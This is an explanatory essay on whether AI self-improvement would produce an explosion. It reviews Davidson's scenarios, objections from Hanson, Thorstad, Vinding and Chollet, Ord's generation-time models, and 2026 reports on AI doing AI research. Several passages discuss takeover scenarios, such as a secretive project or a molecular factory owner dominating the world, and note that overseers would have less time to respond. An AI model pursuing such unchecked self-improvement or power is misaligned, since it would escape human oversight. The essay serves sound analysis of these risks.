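Proponents of the single-explosion and three-stage views agree that machine improvement can feed on itself and that physical limits are probably far off. Davidson and colleagues even think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times faster than recent progress. They disagree with proponents of a single explosion about how quickly success in software would overcome delays in everything else. They describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible.

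In the gradual scenario, improvements in software and chip technology are not enough to make progress accelerate, so the explosion starts only once chip production is automated. It begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, then becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly but slows after roughly a thousandfold gain, and chips and factories later bring a second acceleration. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making so much that there is no noticeable pause.

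The rapid scenario is close to a single explosion, although it still takes months. Davidson and colleagues think a leap from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and new models take time to train. Yudkowsky's molecular factories would bring the two views even closer by removing the need for chip factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the possibility that a technology explosion might produce such technology, but their case for an industrial explosion doesn't depend on it.

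Forethought has moved some way towards the rapid scenario. In 2025 it estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI reached human level. In a later note, it argues that the estimate should start from the more capable AI that would exist just after a software explosion, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

The gradual and bumpy scenarios change the order of events more radically. In both, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion, so the factories are built before the AI that would design them on the single-explosion view. Control would probably also be less concentrated. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States and might leave one company far ahead. An explosion that needed mines, power stations and construction would involve many more countries, including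 China and the Gulf states, whose governments could each speed it up or slow it down.

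## The case that self-improvement slows down

Those who expect a single explosion and those who expect three separate stages both assume that better machines would shorten delays. Sceptics expect new delays to appear about as fast as machines remove the old ones. Most sceptics accept that machines can help design better machines. They doubt that this will make progress accelerate, or that any acceleration could last long enough to leave people far behind.

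Growth can continue indefinitely without an explosion. A blog post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. It grows exponentially, but its owner never suddenly becomes rich. The philosopher David Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) that if machine intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

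Growth can also accelerate for a time and then slow down. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 fitted the trend with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. As Thorstad notes, the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Progress comes from a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a blog debate in 2008. MIRI later published it, together with their live debate from 2011, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a nickname for sudden, runaway growth in AI capability.

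Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each one to make the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had picked the right technology and understood it long before most other people, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The tools had not made the team dramatically more productive, even at improving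 tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

He thinks minds are like cities. New York works well because people have got a huge number of details right, and no theory of cities would let a planner design a far better one all at once. If a mind also has many parts that depend on one another, an AI that can rewrite itself may not know which changes would help.

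The philosopher Magnus Vinding applies the same reasoning to the history of technology. *When Machines Improve Machines* points out that the newest machines have always helped to build the next ones. Engineers design chips on computers, then use the faster computers built with those chips to design the next ones. The software already does calculations that no person could do, so superhuman abilities have been helping to produce more superhuman abilities for decades. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip company Intel as a self-improving system of this kind and observed that its percentage growth had slowed as it got bigger. Vinding expects that if a million times as many workers suddenly started improving AI software, hardware and energy would soon limit their progress. Faster progress would then require a faster-growing economy, which people and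 machines are already working on.

The best reply is that people have remained part of every one of these loops. One slow step limits how much faster a whole job can get, as the month of waiting did in the earlier example of a ten-month project. If people do that step, automating it removes the limit. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2008 that automating one factory operation achieves little while people still control the others, because the factory can't run at full speed until they are all automated. We would therefore expect a long history of useful tools without a runaway before full automation, whether or not an explosion followed. This weakens Vinding's historical argument, but it doesn't address his prediction that chips and energy will run short.

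Yudkowsky's answer to that was the molecular factory, because it would take over its own supply chain. He guessed that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let the Soviet Union take over the world, since nobody there could build the factories that computing depends on, but a single molecular factory might. Its owner could put a laboratory discovery to use within minutes. If digital copies of researchers also thought 10,000 times faster than people, a fifty-minute lead over a rival would amount to almost a year of research.

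Hanson had criticised this kind of self-sufficiency in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky". He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable, but so do small groups that trade with everyone else, and the traders remain far ahead. His argument is convincing as long as specialisation brings large savings. It would be less convincing if one machine could make everything about as cheaply as the world economy does. Yudkowsky assumed this was possible but did not demonstrate it.

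Hanson does not deny that machines improve machines or that progress could accelerate. He says the growth of the human economy has sped up enormously three times, with the appearance of humans, farming and industry. He thinks it could happen again, most likely through computer emulations of human brains. In the debate, Yudkowsky described Hanson's estimate as an economy that doubles every month, which would mean growth of about 4,000-fold in a year.

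Hanson disputes that one small project could go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He put the probability below 1 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. When they debated again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, with more people undecided.

Vinding is more sceptical about growth as a whole. He accepts that world economic growth has sped up in the past, but he thinks recent trends in the economy and in hardware give reason to doubt that it will become explosive.

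### Ideas get harder to find

Hanson's argument is mostly about who would benefit from faster progress, while Thorstad asks whether it could last. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and take the bait. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer.

He gives examples from several fields. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

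Computer chips are the most relevant case because their progress looked steady. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in the industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept up the pace only by putting far more labour and capital into research.

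At one doubling every two years, those 43 years contain about 21 doublings. If the eighteen-fold increase in research effort was spread evenly across them, each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before, which the exponential curve does not show. With a fixed research budget, each doubling would have taken about 14 per cent longer than the last.

But the same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Better chips did not create more human engineers, so the extra effort had to come from outside the loop. If AI systems did the research, doubling the computing power could let twice as many of them work at once, far more than the extra 14 per cent. This is why Davidson and colleagues could be optimistic about chip technology. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the loop adds research effort faster than the difficulty rises.

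Thorstad replies that the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them, and that even a small fall in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds. That is true, but the improvement in the researchers compounds too. His argument is stronger where progress faces a physical limit. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and no number of researchers can keep shrinking them for long. They would have to find a different way to improve computing, possibly with a new kind of factory.

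He also objects that the leading philosophical arguments for an explosion rely on evidence from the beginning of a process. Chalmers's example of Alan Turing comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set the speed of improvement equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort the next improvement requires. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

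Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low partly because engineers could quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain, either by simplifying the program so that it ran faster or by emulating other people with different skills. Thorstad agrees that some early improvements might be easy, but Bostrom himself concedes that diminishing returns could soon follow. For intelligence to reach infinity in 18 months, or even come close, easy improvements would have to keep appearing.

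Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines might approach human intelligence. He also accepts that research can advance quickly for a while, but he denies that it would keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude. He thinks a claim as extraordinary as an explosion needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives it a low probability until its supporters provide some. This is a good reason not to be confident in an explosion. However, it does not establish when the slowdown would begin, and even a brief acceleration could matter a great deal if it began at human level.

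### Intelligence may not be one quantity

Chalmers and Bostrom write as if intelligence could be multiplied. The AI researcher François Chollet rejects this in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017). His one-line summary of the essay on his website attributes the idea of an explosion to misunderstandings about both intelligence and self-improving systems. Yudkowsky quoted and answered much of the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

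Chollet argues that intelligence always develops for a particular body, environment and set of problems. A human brain in an octopus might not learn to control its arms in time to survive, and children who grow up without human culture do not develop normal human abilities. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not by itself increase output. On this account, most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and civilisation as a whole designs AI.

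In support he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered this a trivial result that reveals nothing useful about the limits of AI. Yudkowsky explained why with a method for predicting coin tosses. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it estimates the chance of another head as

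(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

A program that estimates a coin's bias from earlier flips will put the probability of heads at about two-thirds after seeing 150 heads and 75 tails. Averaged over every possible sequence of heads and tails, this method is no better than guessing. But it can learn the bias of any coin, whereas a program that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent is right only for a coin with that bias. A person can also notice a repeating pattern, such as head, tail, tail. Because the real world contains many regularities, one method can be more general than another without being best at everything.

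This answers the claim that general intelligence cannot exist, but it does not supply a unit for measuring it. Chollet himself later proposed one. Thorstad cites his 2019 definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. But a 10 per cent rise in such a score would not necessarily mean that the system had become 10 per cent better at designing its successor, as Chalmers's argument requires.

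Whether progress looks exponential can depend on the choice of unit. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the expected odds by ten, so a player whose rating rises steadily has exponentially improving odds against a fixed opponent. This weakens the survey as evidence of a slowdown, though it supports Chollet's doubts about treating intelligence as a single number.

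Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very similar. John von Neumann's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average, so his career is little evidence of what a machine that much larger or faster could do. Someone who had observed only chimpanzees would not know that a related species could reach the Moon. Yudkowsky adds that the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned.

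Vinding warns against reading too much into such results. A related program, AlphaZero, learned chess in less than a day, but it ran on hardware and algorithms that people had developed over decades. In 100 games against Stockfish, an established chess program, it won 28 and drew 72. Games also have exact rules and clear outcomes, so a program can play millions of them against itself. A machine that was learning to run a mine or a chip factory would get much of its feedback only as fast as the equipment worked.

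Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but saw no reason to assume it would need decades of it. He guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster, without faster computers for their experiments, might speed up progress by a factor of 50. At that rate, ten years of work would take about ten weeks. MIRI offers no measurements for this estimate, but the estimate illustrates how much research could still speed up despite a severe bottleneck.

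In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet claims that bottlenecks prevent self-improving systems from growing exponentially at all, rather than only reducing their gains. He also claims that science has made only linear progress despite growing resources, and judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, although he blames bureaucracy. He points to world economic output as a clear case of exponential growth despite bottlenecks.

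In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet takes a position that is easier to defend. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving. However, he expects another part of the system to become the bottleneck, so progress can speed up for a time but there is usually no explosion.

### Slow growth could still reach space

None of these limits would necessarily keep machines on Earth. A 1,000-tonne industrial colony growing at 2 per cent a year would reach about a million tonnes after 350 years and about 400 billion tonnes after 1,000 years. Such growth would be far slower than the industrial explosion MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, but it could still transform parts of the solar system.

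If Thorstad is right, the first self-replicator might take a very long time to invent. But once it worked, a shortage of discoveries would limit how much the copies improved, not how many there were. Chollet's argument is also compatible with slow expansion, because machines would have centuries to adapt to unfamiliar places.

Vinding also points out that many engines and power systems already achieve 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice more. After that, a growing economy would need more machines and more energy, and it might eventually seek both beyond Earth.

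Hanson's argument is the biggest obstacle, because a colony that depends on the world economy for parts cannot grow without imports. He observed that self-sufficient settlements in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build than ones in space, yet there was little interest in either. The comparison applies less to machines, which don't need air, food or company. In "Dreams of Autarky" he suggested that nearby space might stay uncolonised until people could send large amounts of material there cheaply, and that distant stars might stay uncolonised "for a long long time".

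## Whether each generation of machines can arrive sooner than the last

Better machines add research effort, but harder problems require more of it. Most recent attempts to work out which effect is stronger start from one short equation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this equation makes runaway growth look easier than it is, because it leaves out how long each round of improvement takes.

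### The power-law model

Let *A* be some measure of AI capability. The equation is

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

where ^ means "to the power of". The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* determines how much a gain in capability speeds up the next gain. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, which gives exponential growth. If *r* is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate, and the curve climbs to infinity at a finite date.

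In the table, capability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100 per cent a year.

| *r* | After 6 months | After 5 years | After 9 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 10 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 12 | 30 | Never |
| 1 | 1.6 | 148 | 8,100 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 1,024 | 10 billion | After 10 years |
| 2 | 2 | – | – | After 1 year |

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity, but the date moves further away as the exponent approaches 1. In the table, an exponent of 1.01 would put it at 100 years. Yet after six months, the curves for exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.1 are almost impossible to tell apart.

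Several researchers build *r* from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

rate of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, the effect Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond. With a fixed number of human researchers, *r* is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress cannot sustain even exponential growth.

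The result changes if AI does all the research. Suppose *A* measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, so that doubling *A* lets the same computers do twice as much research. Labour then grows in proportion to *A*, which adds λ to the exponent:

*r* = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2. If the two values are swapped, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

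Other researchers, including Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write the ratio λ/β as *r*. Davidson and colleagues cite a ratio of the same kind, 1.2 doublings of software output for each doubling of research effort. The ratio is above 1 exactly when Ord's exponent is, but it does not give a date. At the table's starting growth rate, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 lead to infinity in 10 years, while λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, which have the same ratio, take 20 years. Measured values are still too uncertain to show whether the ratio for AI research is above or below 1.

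### Solomonoff's and Moravec's speed-ups

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the research that keeps the doublings going. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

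2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After four years the curve reaches infinity, like the earlier series that began with a twelve-month doubling.

Solomonoff's own model used different numbers and included a budget. He assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years, and that the pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, so the cost would halve in two years once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones. A fixed annual budget bought more artificial researchers each year as prices fell. Depending on the budget, the model reached infinity after about 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years. The smallest budget was a hundredth of the largest but took less than five times as long.

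He did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are no longer valid. The weak point in his, he said, was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Computing had become cheaper only because new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, had arrived in time. He still thought that the artificial research community could grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years of his middle case.

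In Jones's terms, Solomonoff assumed that λ is 1 and β is 0, so researchers don't duplicate each other's work and new ideas don't get harder to find. Thorstad cites an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, which is evidence against the second assumption.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest assumptions that would still give a singularity. He first supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, but rejected this as too optimistic because many discoveries make older ones obsolete. If computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, progress is exponential and there is no singularity. But a singularity still occurs if computing power grows with the square of knowledge, for instance because the speed of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge.

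Ord restates the result in terms of generations. If the first generation takes two years and the *n*th works *n*² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, about 2.7 months and so on, for a total of 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the first hundred generations take about 10 years and the first million about 29, but the total grows without limit. The dividing line between a finite and an unlimited total is a speed-up only slightly greater than *n*, written *n* × log *n* × log log *n* and so on. Machines therefore don't have to double in speed every generation, as they do in the four-year example, for the total to be finite.

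### Accelerating without reaching infinity

In the power-law model, any growth that stays faster than exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that his model has this property too, so the two definitions of an explosion cover the same cases. Ord shows that this follows from the equation and is not true in general.

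If the rate of improvement is any function *f*(*A*), a small gain in capability takes a time equal to the gain divided by *f*(*A*). Adding up those times gives the date of the singularity:

time to infinity = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from the starting level upwards.

If this integral is finite, growth is singular, meaning that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If capability *A* improves at a rate of *A* × log *A*, its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential, but the integral is infinite and there is no singularity. Starting from 2, capability reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

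Moravec found this pattern in 2003, and Kurzweil thought it more plausible than a true singularity because a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. It could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each works a little faster as that number grows, because they learn from one another. Ord concedes that the range of such functions is narrow and that a little duplication could move growth outside it. He would treat this case as minor if progress were continuous.

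### Improvement comes in steps

Progress comes in steps, however, because someone has to train each new model, manufacture each new chip or test each new tool before a machine can use it to make the next improvement. The equations leave out this delay between one improvement and the next.

This delay makes a radical difference. Let the rate of improvement be *A*² and start from 2. If progress is continuous and time is in years, capability reaches infinity after six months. If the same rule applies in annual steps, each adding the square of the current level, capability goes

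2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million, 11 trillion

over five years. Those are enormous gains, but there have been only five of them, and a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity. A fixed generation time therefore rules out singular growth, however large each step is.

Even if laboratories work on many improvements at once, starting the next before the last is finished, a fixed delay before each one helps with research still prevents a singularity. Suppose the delay is at least a month. The capability available at the start of a month then limits progress during that month. That progress is finite, so the next month also starts from a finite level, and so on. Li and colleagues prove this for models with any fixed delay in the feedback. Growth can still be extraordinarily fast. In their result, the number of digits in *A* eventually multiplies by λ/β during each delay. If the ratio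 is 1.4 and the delay is a year, the number of digits eventually grows by 40 per cent a year.

A singularity is possible if the generation times themselves shrink towards zero. Let *T*ₙ be the time that the *n*th round takes and Δ*A*ₙ the capability it adds. Ord's theorem states that

*A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if Σ*T*ₙ is finite and ΣΔ*A*ₙ is infinite.

Capability passes every finite level within a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the times had no finite total, only finitely many generations would fit before any given date, and if the gains had a finite total, capability could never rise by more than that amount. When both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish within a finite time, and their combined gains carry capability past any finite level.

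Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the generation times are 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each round multiplies capability by 2^*A*, where *A* is the current capability. Capability starts at 1 and rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after just over two years to a number with 620 digits. But the sum of the generation times grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

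In the other case, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which shrinks very slightly faster, and adds only 1/*n* to capability. Capability does reach infinity, after about 100 years. But after a million generations, which take about 13 years, it has risen by only about 14 points. The theorem perfectly separates singular from non-singular growth, but it does not show which of two processes will be more capable next year, or even in fifty years.

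Generation time and doubling time need to be kept separate. In the annual example that began at 2, capability doubles about every 7.6 months during the first year, 4.3 months during the second, 2.2 during the third and 1.1 during the fourth. On a chart, those doubling times would seem to be heading for zero at a finite date. But each generation still takes a year, so there is no singularity.

### A floor under the generation time

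Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that organises how a model works on a task, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months, and replacing the current method of printing advanced chips could take decades. He expects very short improvement loops, such as rewriting the scaffold, to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same.

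In the following example, each generation of machines doubles capability. The first generation takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month.

| Generation | Time taken (months) | Total time (months) | Capability | Total time without a floor (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 2 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 8 | 42 |
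| 4 | 3 | 45 | 16 | 45 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 32 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 47.5 | 64 | 47.25 |
| 7 | 1 | 48.5 | 128 | 47.63 |
| 17 | 1 | 58.5 | 131,072 | 48.00 |

With the one-month floor, capability reaches only 64 at 48 months, when it would otherwise become infinite. Growth is super-exponential for the first 46.5 months and then exponential, with capability doubling every month, which still multiplies it by 4,096 every year.

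Growth after the fifth generation also depends on how much each generation improves on the last. If every generation added a fixed amount, growth would be linear. If each generation squared capability instead of doubling it, growth would stay super-exponential despite the floor.

Extra researchers or computers cannot remove such a floor unless they shorten the loop. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev (2026) compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress has become. He calls the ratio a reproduction number, *R*. Like *k* in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor, *R* has a threshold of 1, above which the extra progress caused by feedback amplifies itself. If an improvement takes time τ to increase research ability, the rate of amplification can approach but not exceed (ln *R*)/τ, however much research is going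 on. If *R* is 2 and the delay is six months, the extra progress cannot double faster than every six months. Shortening the delay to three months would double that maximum rate.

Ord supports the floor by listing feedback loops, but he does not measure how short they could become, which is the weak point in his argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 review, found no direct evidence on how far time-intensive processes could hold up progress. The floor is very plausibly above zero, since experiments and computation both take time, but it is much harder to say whether it is closer to a day or a year.

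### Ceilings and the phases of an explosion

A minimum time between generations would break the condition on times, and a ceiling on capability would break the condition on gains. Ord expects progress to reach both limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game from a bad enough position and could not predict every chaotic system. Its resources would also be limited, because the galaxy has only about 200 billion stars and travel speed would make growth beyond the galaxy slow.

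Progress could stop much earlier than that. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network far worse than some other kind of AI. Training data may lack knowledge that people never put into words. The AI that starts the process may also have flaws that its successors inherit. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an explosion would end in perfect rationality, or that every explosion would end at the same level.

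A simple way to include a ceiling is to subtract a term that starts small:

rate of improvement = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

When capability is a tenth of the ceiling *K*, it still grows at 90 per cent of its original percentage rate. The rate has halved when capability reaches half of *K*, and it falls to zero at *K*. In Burtsev's model, a limit makes research harder until the reproduction number drops below 1. A new scientific approach could then raise the limit and restart the process, so a plateau might not be permanent.

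Ord combines the floor and the ceiling in a trajectory that he finds quite plausible:

1. Human researchers improve AI at an exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and growth becomes super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth continues as a much faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

To see how much difference the singularity itself makes, suppose that capability in the earlier example stops after 20 doublings, at about a million times its starting level. The time needed to reach that level depends on the floor.

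| Shortest possible generation | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|
| No floor | 4 years |
| 1 month | 5 years 1½ months |
| 3 months | 7 years 9 months |
| 12 months | 21 years |

A minimum of one month per generation rules out the singularity but delays reaching the ceiling by little more than a year. Raising the minimum from one month to twelve adds almost 16 years. For anyone trying to prepare, how short a generation can be in practice matters much more than whether the idealised curve has a singularity.

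### What the curve measures

All these results depend on what *A* stands for. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that progress in intelligence, like progress in chess, can look exponential on one scale and linear on another.

Ord finds that the choice of scale affects some claims more than others. A quantity can grow super-exponentially while its logarithm grows only exponentially or more slowly, so whether progress counts as super-exponential may depend on which of the two is measured. But if a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so switching between them cannot create or remove a singularity.

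Some changes of measure can remove a singularity. A machine that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks. At 99.9 per cent, it makes one in 1,000, and at 100 per cent the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite. That measure has a singularity at the point where the success rate is simply 100 per cent. Similarly, the equations for black holes published in 1916 gave an infinity at a black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

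Ord thinks this could happen with one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon calculated by the AI-testing organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do a task that the system completes in half of its attempts. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at original thinking, and another system might do the same work with far less computing.

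Efficiency is also an imperfect measure of capability. In the power-law model, making AI more efficient is equivalent to adding researchers, which Ord points out is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, so even unlimited computing power might not make AI good at tasks whose answers can't be checked this way.

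Tadepalli argues that treating research effort as a single number implausibly implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a given computer can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers must cover more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the slower of the two improves quickly enough.

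Ord regards the efficiency model as a rough lower bound, because machines could also use their research time to become more intelligent. That is reasonable once AI can do all the research. Before then, Tadepalli's bottleneck could make progress slower than the model predicts.

### What an observer could tell

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, capability would be about 300 times higher after a year, but it would still be finite at every later date. Rising growth rates are therefore evidence that progress is accelerating, but they are not evidence of a singularity, in which capability would become infinite within a finite time.

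No finite run of data can confirm a true singularity, because the theorem's conditions concern all future generations. In the example with a one-month floor, the first 46.5 months are the same with or without the floor. Ord therefore treats measurements of *r* as limited evidence. He wants to know whether *r* is changing and how far generation times could fall, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their main stages of training take.

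Even ordinary acceleration may be difficult to spot early. Li and colleagues model improvements that arrive at random, but more often as capability rises. Suppose each improvement raises capability by 10 per cent, *r* is 1.39 in the power-law equation, and an observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of either a false alarm or a missed acceleration. By their formula, the observer needs roughly 29 improvements to distinguish acceleration from a steady rate, by which time capability has grown about sixteenfold. This observer sees every improvement as soon as it arrives and knows in advance what both patterns should look like, so someone working from public model releases would need longer.

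### Fast growth without a singularity

Many supporters of the intelligence explosion argument do not need intelligence to become infinite. Good's argument concerns machines far more intelligent than humans, and Chalmers's stops at AI++, a finite level. Both require repeated gains, which are possible even if each generation takes some minimum time. A minimum time is a bigger problem for models such as Bostrom's, in which intelligence rises from a thousandfold gain to infinity in about three days. That rise cannot happen if each generation needs even a week.

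Ord also stresses that growth may not be safe or manageable even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, each calendar year would bring ten years of progress at the old pace. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance, even though the growth curve would keep the same shape.

The minimum time per generation matters even more for a process that is supposed to extend beyond the laboratory. With the three-month software loop and three-year factory loop compared earlier, doubling in each round makes software 16 times more capable in a year but adds only 26 per cent to the number of factories. A single explosion would have to shorten both loops, and the factory loop includes physical construction work such as pouring concrete.

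## What AI research done by AI shows so far

Those equations show when self-improvement would run away, but not whether present-day AI meets the conditions. In 2026 the leading AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released enough information to attempt an estimate. AI takes part in most of Anthropic's research, and the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. It is still unclear whether each improvement adds enough research ability to keep progress accelerating without a growing supply of people and chips.

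### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI system, Claude, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it completed the work with only high-level supervision. The figure had been 1 per cent five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, a level of ability it calls "research intern". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites both reports as evidence that the companies are rapidly automating AI research.

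Both measures come from the companies themselves, and they describe who does the work rather than how much sooner the next model arrives. Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes on Intel, looked at the details behind them in September. He points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that in Anthropic's chart, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none entirely on its own.

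OpenAI's chart separates tasks that its models finished alone from those where people helped. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded alone 86 per cent of the time. At about 15 minutes, they succeeded alone 80 per cent of the time. The task length for that 80 per cent success rate was no longer in July than the average for the first seven months of the year. The claim about tasks lasting days is compatible with this if people step in along the way.

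In METR's tests, by comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 80 per cent of coding tasks that take a person three hours. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but a twelvefold gap suggests that tidy test problems are a poor guide to real research. Reliability matters even more over a whole project, because a system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on each step, and cannot correct its failures, will complete ten steps in a row only 11 per cent of the time.

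### Whether progress has sped up

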